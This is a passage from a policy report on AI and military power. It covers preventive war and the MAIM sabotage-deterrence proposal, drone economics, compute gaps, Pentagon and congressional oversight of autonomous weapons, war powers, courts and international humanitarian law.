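or 5%, and on average three survive. To have a 95% chance of disabling them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.98% with each. The assumption of independence favours the defender here. One flaw in a shared command system could disable every warhead at once, though an attacker could hardly be sure of that without trying it.

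Mass production of autonomous weapons depends more on industry than on AI, so the United States could lead in AI and still be unable to outproduce China. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, many of them presumably civilian. The target in an American plan is 300,000 military drones by 2027.

Even a state that could win might decide not to fight. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from one that lets a state win with almost no sacrifice or risk. A war to subdue China could divert resources from a fast-growing American economy, and any surviving Chinese warheads would put American cities at risk.

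### Why a rival might act first

The chain has many weak points, but a rival state can't be sure that it will break. A state that expects to fall far behind is in the position of Fearon's declining state, which may start a preventive war, attacking while it still can to stop its rival from becoming stronger. AI could make the decline unusually sudden. Brundage points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had a long time to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to talk to each other, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

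A rough calculation shows how doubt restrains a rival. Suppose that war would cost it 20 and subjugation would cost it 100, and that an attack would reliably end the danger. It then prefers to attack once it puts the chance of subjugation above 20%. Patell and Guest separate three things the rival may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use it to destroy other states' sovereignty. If the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 60%, the combined chance is

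0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18

or 18%, and the rival waits. If a technical breakthrough raises the first figure to 80%, the result is 29% and the rival attacks, although American intentions have not changed.

There are good reasons to expect states to be more cautious than this. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a worse strategic position. Either side's fear of falling behind would be especially dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

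Fear could also cause a war even if no state decides to start a preventive one. *Against racing to AGI*, by two of the same authors, describes nuclear powers that worry about losing their weapons to a surprise attack. They would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. This could happen even if AI couldn't find the weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each state would make it known that it will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as one activity that would justify sabotage.

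Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would threaten to attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The state might start with cyber attacks on training runs, then secretly cut a data centre's power or cables, and fire missiles at it only if those warnings failed.

Researchers at RAND object that the threat of sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop. The state loses its programme if it halts, and loses no more if rivals sabotage it, so continuing at least gives it a chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. Their reply is a stronger argument that the threat would slow a determined state than that it would stop one.

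In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But sabotage can cause a useful delay without destroying every site. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the largest data centres are hard to hide and depend on fragile supply chains.

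The proposal also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's proponents acknowledge. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and strike by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. They point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyber attack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

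Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American development by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25%. These are personal estimates, but they show how a plan can seem plausible at each step and still probably fail.

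Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting the pace of AI. MAIM relies instead on a threat of sabotage, which works only while data centres are exposed. Which approach is better depends largely on how AI advances. Mazarr expects many small and uneven gains, which would give no country a sudden chance at dominance. If automated research instead produced a sudden leap, strong defences could protect a state that was about to dominate the others.

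### Can a leading state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not destroy their sovereignty even if it became able to. Even an aggressive government could promise this, so they look for signals that such a government would lose too much by faking.

| When the state pays | Example | Why an aggressive state might still pretend |
|---|---|---|
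| Whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow its rules | It would pay the same price to avoid being attacked |
| Only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | A dominant state may no longer need its reputation |
| Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips kept in another country, which could seize or destroy them | It may become so rich that the loss is trivial, or take the chips back by force |

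In their model, an aggressive state that gains V from using its advantage and loses m by breaking its promise keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V

If a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 10 from disgrace, it will break its word. Economic growth makes the problem worse. Suppose a country hands over chips worth 5% of its annual income. If its economy then grew tenfold and the chips kept their value, they would be worth 0.5% of its income.

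One of the more practical proposals is to make the president consult Congress before a first strike, a surprise attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. At present, presidents start "limited" operations on their own, report to Congress within 48 hours and have 60 days before they must end hostilities, by which time a first strike could be long over.

Whether a new law covered attacks by autonomous systems would depend heavily on its wording. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A brief attack by autonomous systems could meet neither condition, much as quick operations with few soldiers went ahead without a vote in Britain. Secret operations have their own exemptions, which let a president limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional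 leaders, or give no advance notice and explain "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest propose a fixed deadline and notice to more committees.

A rival would have reason to doubt these signals. The Trump administration maintained that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme needed no congressional approval. Congress could also repeal the law, and an election could bring in a president with different aims. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do in advance that would bind it once it was dominant.

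A technical guarantee, in which American AI systems would refuse to help attack another state's sovereignty, would be stronger. But to trust it, rivals would have to check every advanced model and be confident that there were no secret ones. They might also doubt that the Pentagon would accept such models, since it excluded Anthropic partly over restrictions trained into Claude.

Restraint does not have to convince a rival completely, however. In the earlier example, the breakthrough raised the chance of subjugation to 29%. If American signals then halved the rival's estimate that the United States would use its advantage, from 60% to 30%, the chance would fall to

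0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.14

or 14%, and the rival would wait. Signals could therefore prevent a war when the rival is uncertain, but probably not when it is convinced that the United States is close to dominance and wants to use it. They could also backfire. A new rule for AI-designed weapons might persuade a rival that such weapons are coming.

### The case that AI spreads power

Ukraine's defence against Russia suggests that AI can help a weaker state resist a stronger one. Ferguson writes that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and that drones cause 70% to 80% of Russian casualties. The AI on board can be modest. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, running on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a leading AI chip.

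Analysts measure the economics of such weapons with a cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side loses with what the other spends to cause that loss. Ukraine reported hitting about 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026. At the rate Ferguson gives, it used between 310,000 and 620,000 drones that month:

310,000 ÷ 180,000 ≈ 1.7 and 620,000 ÷ 180,000 ≈ 3.4

Each hit took about two or three drones, so an attack destroyed more value than it cost if the target was worth more than those drones, as a truck or an artillery piece usually is. The estimate is rough because some drones only scout, a hit does not always destroy its target, and the count is Ukraine's own.

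The cost ratio can be just as bad for a defender who shoots drones down. Ferguson writes that single American missiles cost millions of dollars and that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they face. As an invented example that fits this description, suppose a $2 million missile destroys a $20,000 drone. The ratio is 100 to 1, and an attack by 1,000 drones costs the attacker $20 million and the defender $2 billion. The defender is still right to fire if each drone would otherwise destroy something worth more than $2 million, but it may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

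An expensive drone can cost far more than the missile that shoots it down. In 2019, Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone with a missile. Even if the missile cost $5 million, the drone cost 26 times as much. AI disperses power when it makes cheap weapons effective, but it helps a state much less if that state can afford only a few expensive ones.

Open-weight models also spread capability. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and no supplier can later forbid military use. Governments have limited control over who can build such models. According to Gupta and Reddie, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with American export controls. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers, which does not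 require a leading language model.

Ferguson still thinks that AI strongly favours major powers. In this view, a few giants will replace small drone makers, as happened with early internet companies, and fleets run by large AI models in data centres will defeat drones that act alone or in small groups. Ferguson argues that Ukraine has held out only because Russia is incompetent and has worse AI. If so, Ukraine's success is weak evidence of how a small state would fare against China or a better-prepared United States.

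Armed groups provide even less evidence about AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that human skill, not AI, has spread from war zones so far.

### The gap in computing capacity

Computing capacity is much less evenly distributed than drones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s.

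Two sites can't show the whole national gap, but chip production points the same way. AI chips need fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028 it expects these advantages to be 11 and 9 times. Multiplying them gives Nvidia's lead in total computing power:

73 × 3 ≈ 220 in 2026 and 11 × 9 ≈ 100 in 2028

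Huawei would halve the gap but still produce only about 1% as much as Nvidia. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the United States and China, because Nvidia sells its chips around the world and Chinese companies have sources other than Huawei.

The American government could narrow the gap itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration authorised sales of the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

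This gap matters most for capabilities that need huge amounts of computing, such as automated AI research, large-scale cyber operations and the search for hidden nuclear forces. These are likely to concentrate power in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Small drones with simple target-recognition software disperse power, because many states can build or buy them. Mass production also concentrates power, but mainly in China, so the two countries' advantages partly offset each other.

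For now, small states have mostly gained the power to resist. Cheap drones can make a country harder to conquer, and Ukraine's longest-range drones can hit Russian refineries up to 1,000 miles away, but they don't let a small state overpower a large one. If AI can enable a state to overpower every rival, it would be a state with far more computing capacity and industry. Drones that protect a small state from its neighbours could still concentrate power inside it if its leader came to need fewer soldiers.

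## Checks by legislatures, courts and auditors

A leader who needs fewer soldiers may still need a budget, a vote in parliament or a favourable court ruling. How well these checks work depends largely on what triggers them. A parliament that votes only on sending troops has no vote if the leader sends only machines, and a court can't rule on a strike that nobody can challenge.

| Check | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it can stop | How a government can avoid it |
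|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior weapons review | Four Pentagon officials | A plan to develop or field an autonomous weapon | The weapon | An exemption, a waiver or a new directive |
| Operational testing | A Pentagon testing office | A major weapon nears full production | Full production, until the tests are done | A smaller testing budget |
| Audit | GAO, for Congress | A request or a law | Nothing directly | Accept the findings and change little |
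| Defence bill and budget | Congress | The yearly cycle | A programme, a command or a war | One-time money or existing powers |
| War Powers Resolution | Congress | Armed forces enter hostilities | A war, after 60 days | A veto, or a narrow reading of "hostilities" |
| Approval in advance | The German parliament | Soldiers are likely to join armed operations | A deployment before it begins | An emergency that ends quickly |
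| Judicial review | Courts | A lawsuit by someone with a recognised injury | An order or a policy | Secrecy and judges' deference |

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons mainly by who chooses the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses a particular target or a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. The weapon may then track the target, time the shot and home in. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. Ordering a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't count as choosing a target, so a weapon that carried out that order would be autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and stop an attack. According to Just Security,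 people routinely confuse these categories, which could lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys a weapon.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off the attack or ask an operator. Lawyers also review the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

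Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but it doesn't define the phrase or require a person to approve each attack. The standard is flexible because one fixed rule wouldn't suit both a crew defending a ship against a volley of missiles, who have seconds to respond, and the planners of an attack on a building, who may have weeks. However, the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the same department as the officials who want the weapon.

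The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so most of its work in Iran probably did not need senior review. The directive would have required that review for a drone that chose a single target itself, but not for software that helped produce a list of 1,000 targets.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews, which lets one official's decision replace the approval of four. The president can dismiss all five officials, so the reviews protect better against a careless programme manager than against a determined president. In 2025 Congress added an outside check by requiring the Pentagon to report waivers to lawmakers. They can respond with questions or budget cuts, but the weapon may already be in use by then.

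### A revision without a vote

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. CSIS points out that the memorandum also requires a review every year. This is the first fixed review schedule since the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

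Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but each one is also a chance to loosen the rule. Loosening is almost certainly the intent, because one of the order's stated aims is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The order also bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, so this clause clarifies commanders' duty without narrowing what they may do.

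Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected a week after the order. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American soldiers or civilians in allied countries. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces, and an enemy could try to trick a weapon into causing such an accident. Allies' permission limits American force because few distant operations are possible without foreign bases. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. One senator cannot compel an answer or block the revision.

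### The Senate's rules and the negotiated bill

The secretary of defence could not loosen the directive alone if Congress turned it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also say more about what that phrase demands:

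- operators must be able to supervise a weapon and exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force;
- they must have a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control;
- the weapon must give the people in charge enough data to monitor it;
- the military must keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

A separate repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Records of what the software recommended, and on what evidence, could matter even more. After Minab, most of what the public learned about the mistake came from anonymous officials. Such records would have given investigators a better source, provided that the Pentagon let investigators see them.

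The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This narrow ban would still allow software to choose where nuclear missiles were aimed, which a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have forbidden, and to advise a president to launch. In a crisis lasting minutes, a president who had only a machine's recommendation to go on might formally make the decision but have little real part in it.

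In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The draft is vaguer about domestic surveillance than several Democratic bills. It mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority agreed to include. Support from both parties was a good sign that the rules would survive, but committee drafts often change in the final negotiations.

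The House passed its own version on 22 July. Those negotiations have since ended, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text on 8 December. The text is not yet law. Both chambers must still pass it, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has several sections on testing in its research title. They cover deputy directors for the Pentagon's testing office, the availability of that office's annual reports, and an alternative way to test certain programmes. Another section creates or changes a "test and evaluation repository", which, judging by its name, would hold test results rather than records of accidents in the field. No section heading in the procurement and research titles mentions human responsibility,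 shut-off methods, target records or nuclear launch. Congress often puts such general policies in later titles, so these headings don't show whether the negotiators kept or dropped the Senate's rules.

Even if the rules become law, they will need someone to enforce them. Congress usually learns whether the Pentagon has obeyed from reports that the Pentagon writes. The number it requires grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael has suggested that AI could draft a yearly report in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200. If every report took that long, the saving would be

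1,400 × (200 − 5) = 273,000 hours

a year, or the work of more than 130 people. That would free staff for other duties, and Congress might get its reports on time. But the 200 hours also forced someone to read the documents and notice what was wrong with them. An official who only skims a draft may sign a report that leaves out the main problem, and the committee's staff would have no way to tell.

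### Auditors and testers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better placed to find problems at the Pentagon than the Pentagon's own inspector general, because it works for Congress and only Congress can remove its head. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other agencies. But GAO cannot order the Pentagon to do anything.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. The principles date from 2020, and a 2021 memo added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. A later plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR that the tenets are non-binding guidance.

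GAO surveyed officials who worked on ten AI projects, including software that recognises targets. Their answers appear in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials who had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials whose project requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
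| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The six officials who reported risks may have been the most careful, since a team that looks for risks usually finds some. The four projects whose requirements didn't match the tenets are more worrying, although some of the projects were at an early stage and most teams had taken at least first steps. The survey shows that the problem exists, but ten projects are too few to show how common it is. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, and GAO drew its ten from selected parts of the department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

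GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill seven vacancies in the Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach the whole department how to apply the guidelines. That figure doesn't depend on a sample. The office above the division has also lost standing. The chief AI officer reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, and now reports to Michael, the under secretary for research, who has led the effort to deploy AI faster. An official who finds a safety problem must therefore raise it with Michael, whose programme it would delay.

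GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and clarify how its forum on responsible AI should work. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, eight days later. That is too little time to prove neglect, and the expectation that the posts would stay empty is stronger evidence of the department's priorities.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would have it check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

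A simple calculation shows what fewer tests could mean. Suppose that a weapon passes 299 independent trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true error rate were 1%, a run that good would have only a 5% chance of happening:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

Testers can then be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. With a third as many trials, the same perfect record rules out only rates above about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is also about 0.05. For a campaign of 1,000 attacks, this raises the upper limit on expected mistakes from about 10 to about 30. Simulation could replace some of the lost trials, but it is least reliable for tricks and conditions its designers did not anticipate.

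Hegseth argues for speed because delay is dangerous too. In January 2026 he complained of "committee cycles measured in months and years" and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is persuasive for a system that protects soldiers from drones today, since every month of testing is a month without protection. Software also improves through use, and a test of last year's model reveals little about this year's, but that is a reason to test more often. The argument for speed is weakest for target selection in a war that the United States could choose not to fight, where a delay does little harm and a mistake can kill a classroom of children. Hegseth also assumes that somebody has measured the effects of imperfect alignment, which is less likely when testing and oversight offices are smaller.

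### One command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had already centralised part of this work in the summer, when he issued a memo creating a single manager for unmanned systems. The new command is meant to be working by 1 October 2027. The two people setting it up report directly to Hegseth.

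Congress has a strong position in principle, because creating a unified combatant command requires a law. The Senate must also confirm the command's four-star commander, whom the Pentagon plans to nominate by 7 January 2027. Under a Pentagon memo of 30 November, the organisers must consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December. But if Congress does not pass a law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

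Delegation cannot give the new headquarters powers that Hegseth doesn't have or money that Congress has refused, but he can still hand it many of his existing powers over buying, training and staff. By the time Congress debated a law, the command could have people, contracts and habits that would be hard to undo. Lawmakers could normally stop a new command by doing nothing, but to stop this one they would have to pass a ban or withhold money.

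The Senate committee's own draft recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command, so the plan is not simply an executive seizure of power. Scattered programmes can waste money on drones that don't work together, and Congress would find it easier to question one commander than a dozen programme offices. The danger is that the services would lose their ability to reject software separately, as the Army can now do even when the Navy has accepted it. If one headquarters chose the software and trained the operators for every service, a leader who wanted machines loyal to one person would need to win over far fewer people.

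### War powers and Iran

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, requires the president to report hostilities to Congress within 48 hours and to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves them. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

The War Powers Resolution originally let Congress order an early withdrawal by majority vote, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court undermined that power in 1983, when *INS v. Chadha* struck down similar provisions in other laws. Congress now uses resolutions that the president can veto, so it needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a war the president wants to continue, and 34 senators can prevent that. A president who asked permission first would need a majority in each chamber, so in practice the law gives presidents a reason to act before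 asking.

After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, both chambers of Congress voted to bar further hostilities against Iran without their approval. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the Senate voted 49 to 44 to override him, short of the two-thirds majority required. In June 2025, days after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, the Senate rejected a similar resolution by 53 votes to 47.

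The war that began on 28 February 2026 tested the 60-day limit. If the 60 days started on 2 March, when a report was due, they ended on 1 May, and the extra 30 days ended on 31 May. The war was still going on in November. The House Armed Services Committee held "politically charged debates" about it before approving its defence bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

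A defence bill is one of the best places to limit a war, because a president who vetoed it would also block a military pay rise and new ships. But according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026), negotiators left limits on the Iran war out of the final US bill. They did decline to authorise the $350 billion in one-time funding that the administration wanted. Congress was therefore much more willing to resist the president over how to fund the military than over how he used it.

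Automation could make the War Powers Resolution easier to avoid. In 2011, President Obama continued the air campaign in Libya beyond the 60 days that the resolution allows for hostilities without congressional approval. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. By then American drones were carrying out some of the strikes. On this reading, a force that put no American personnel at risk could bomb a country for months without triggering the 60-day limit. Congress could prevent this by defining hostilities according to the force used and the harm done to the other side.

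### Germany's parliamentary approval

The German government must normally win a vote in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends soldiers on an armed mission abroad. The Constitutional Court inferred this rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the details. In the proposed mandate, the government states the mission, area, duration, cost, forces' capabilities and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the mandate but not amend it, and it can withdraw its approval later.

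The main difference from the American system is that when lawmakers do nothing, a German mission cannot start, while an American one usually continues. German governments generally avoid defeat by consulting their coalition partners before they write a mandate, so the rule affects decisions even though the Bundestag has hardly ever rejected a mandate.

The German government can act first in an emergency, but must then seek parliament's approval. In February 2011 German soldiers flew civilians out of Libya without a vote. The court ruled in 2015 that the government had not needed approval afterwards, since the operation was already over. Small missions can go through a simplified procedure, in which parliament's silence counts as consent. As in Britain, quick or small operations are the easiest to carry out without a debate.

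The German law requiring parliamentary approval for military deployments applies when soldiers are involved in an armed operation, or are likely to be. This could leave a gap for autonomous weapons, but German courts have read "involved" broadly. In 2008 the Constitutional Court held that the government should have sought approval for German crews on NATO surveillance planes over Turkey during the Iraq war, although the crews fired nothing. By that reasoning, a soldier in Germany who supervised an armed drone abroad would probably count. Limits on troop numbers would do less to limit the scale of a war, because 50 soldiers with thousands of drones could fight a much larger one than 50 with rifles. The Bundestag could insist that mandates also limit the number of weapons.

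Critics of the German rule argue that it makes the country a slow and unpredictable ally. A vote can take weeks, and NATO units that depend on German crews may have to wait. This is a real drawback, especially when an ally needs help at once. But the emergency exception solves much of the problem by letting the government send help immediately and seek approval while the mission is under way.

### Secrecy and the courts

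In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks worries that the use of AI inside national security agencies will make it much harder for Congress, courts and the public to judge whether the government is acting lawfully and competently. The agencies are the first black box, because secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what they do. AI is the second, because even the people who use it may not be able to explain why it reached a result.

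Secrecy and software that is hard to explain are separate obstacles to oversight, and removing one leaves the other in place. A member of Congress with a security clearance might learn that software had nominated a target but find that nobody could explain the nomination, while an engineer who could explain the software might have no clearance to see the strike. The target records in the Senate's draft would help explain nominations. To get past the secrecy, Congress would also have to give enough staff the clearances and technical training to read those records. The Brennan Center's complaint that the Pentagon hides even basic facts about its AI from Congress suggests that this is a long way off.

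Courts face the same secrecy, and American judges usually dismiss lawsuits over military force before considering the evidence, for three main reasons. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal injury that a court recognises. Judges leave "political questions" to the elected branches. The government can also withhold evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

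Members of Congress sued President Clinton over the 1999 air war in Yugoslavia. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2000 that they lacked standing, partly because Congress could have voted to stop the war. In 2010 a judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government wanted to kill in Yemen. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki the next year.

Another case decided in 2010 is closer to Minab. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the U.S. government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued, but the full D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it did not want to second-guess the president's decision to attack. Families in Minab would face the same obstacle, and the law that lets people sue the U.S. government for negligence also excludes injuries abroad and those caused by combat in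 wartime.

Judges have good reasons to be cautious about reviewing individual strikes. They cannot easily tell a sound military judgement from a bad one, and a hearing in the middle of a campaign could expose a plan. But courts need not stay out of every military dispute. The court that blocked the National Guard's deployment in Chicago was judging events on American streets, under a statute with a fairly clear condition. Anthropic likewise had a visible injury and could point to steps that Congress had required and Hegseth had skipped.

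Congress could make its rules on military AI easier to enforce by requiring the Pentagon to keep records, complete reviews and send reports. Judges are unlikely to decide whether a weapon allowed "appropriate" human judgement in a particular attack, but they could more easily decide whether the Pentagon had met those requirements. Someone would still need standing to sue, and Congress would have to specify in the law who that is.

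## International rules on autonomous weapons

Legislatures and courts can restrain only their own government. If they fail, other countries can appeal to international law, which limits when states may use force and how they may fight. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to decide whether to make one.

### What existing law requires

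The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself or an ally against an armed attack, and the Security Council may authorise force. A state that invades its neighbour with drones breaks the Charter just as it would with infantry.

Once fighting has begun, international humanitarian law applies to both sides, whoever started it. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons:

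- distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians;
- proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect;
- precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off the attack if it turns out to be protected.

Proportionality is especially hard to leave to a machine. A bridge has more military value on the day an enemy column needs to cross it, so the same attack can be lawful that day and unlawful the next. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance all the attacks it may carry out later. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law.

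Neither the UN Charter nor humanitarian law addresses how many people control a force. Under the Charter, an invasion is unlawful whether a dictator orders it or a parliament votes for it. Under humanitarian law, the legality of an attack depends on its target and the harm the attacker could foresee. One person who commanded a million machines could comply with humanitarian law as long as the machines hit only enemy tanks. A robot force that seized its own country's parliament might break neither body of law, because the Charter governs force between states and humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Human rights law and the country's constitution would still apply, but a successful plotter would control the courts that enforce them.

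The resolution has a similar gap. It does not mention that a government might come to need fewer people to use force, though its list of dangers includes an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups.

### Two tiers of rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols limit particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many governments want a "two-tier" agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

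The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed detailed rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require that a person can supervise the weapons and switch them off. In November 2026 the ICRC (2026) told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

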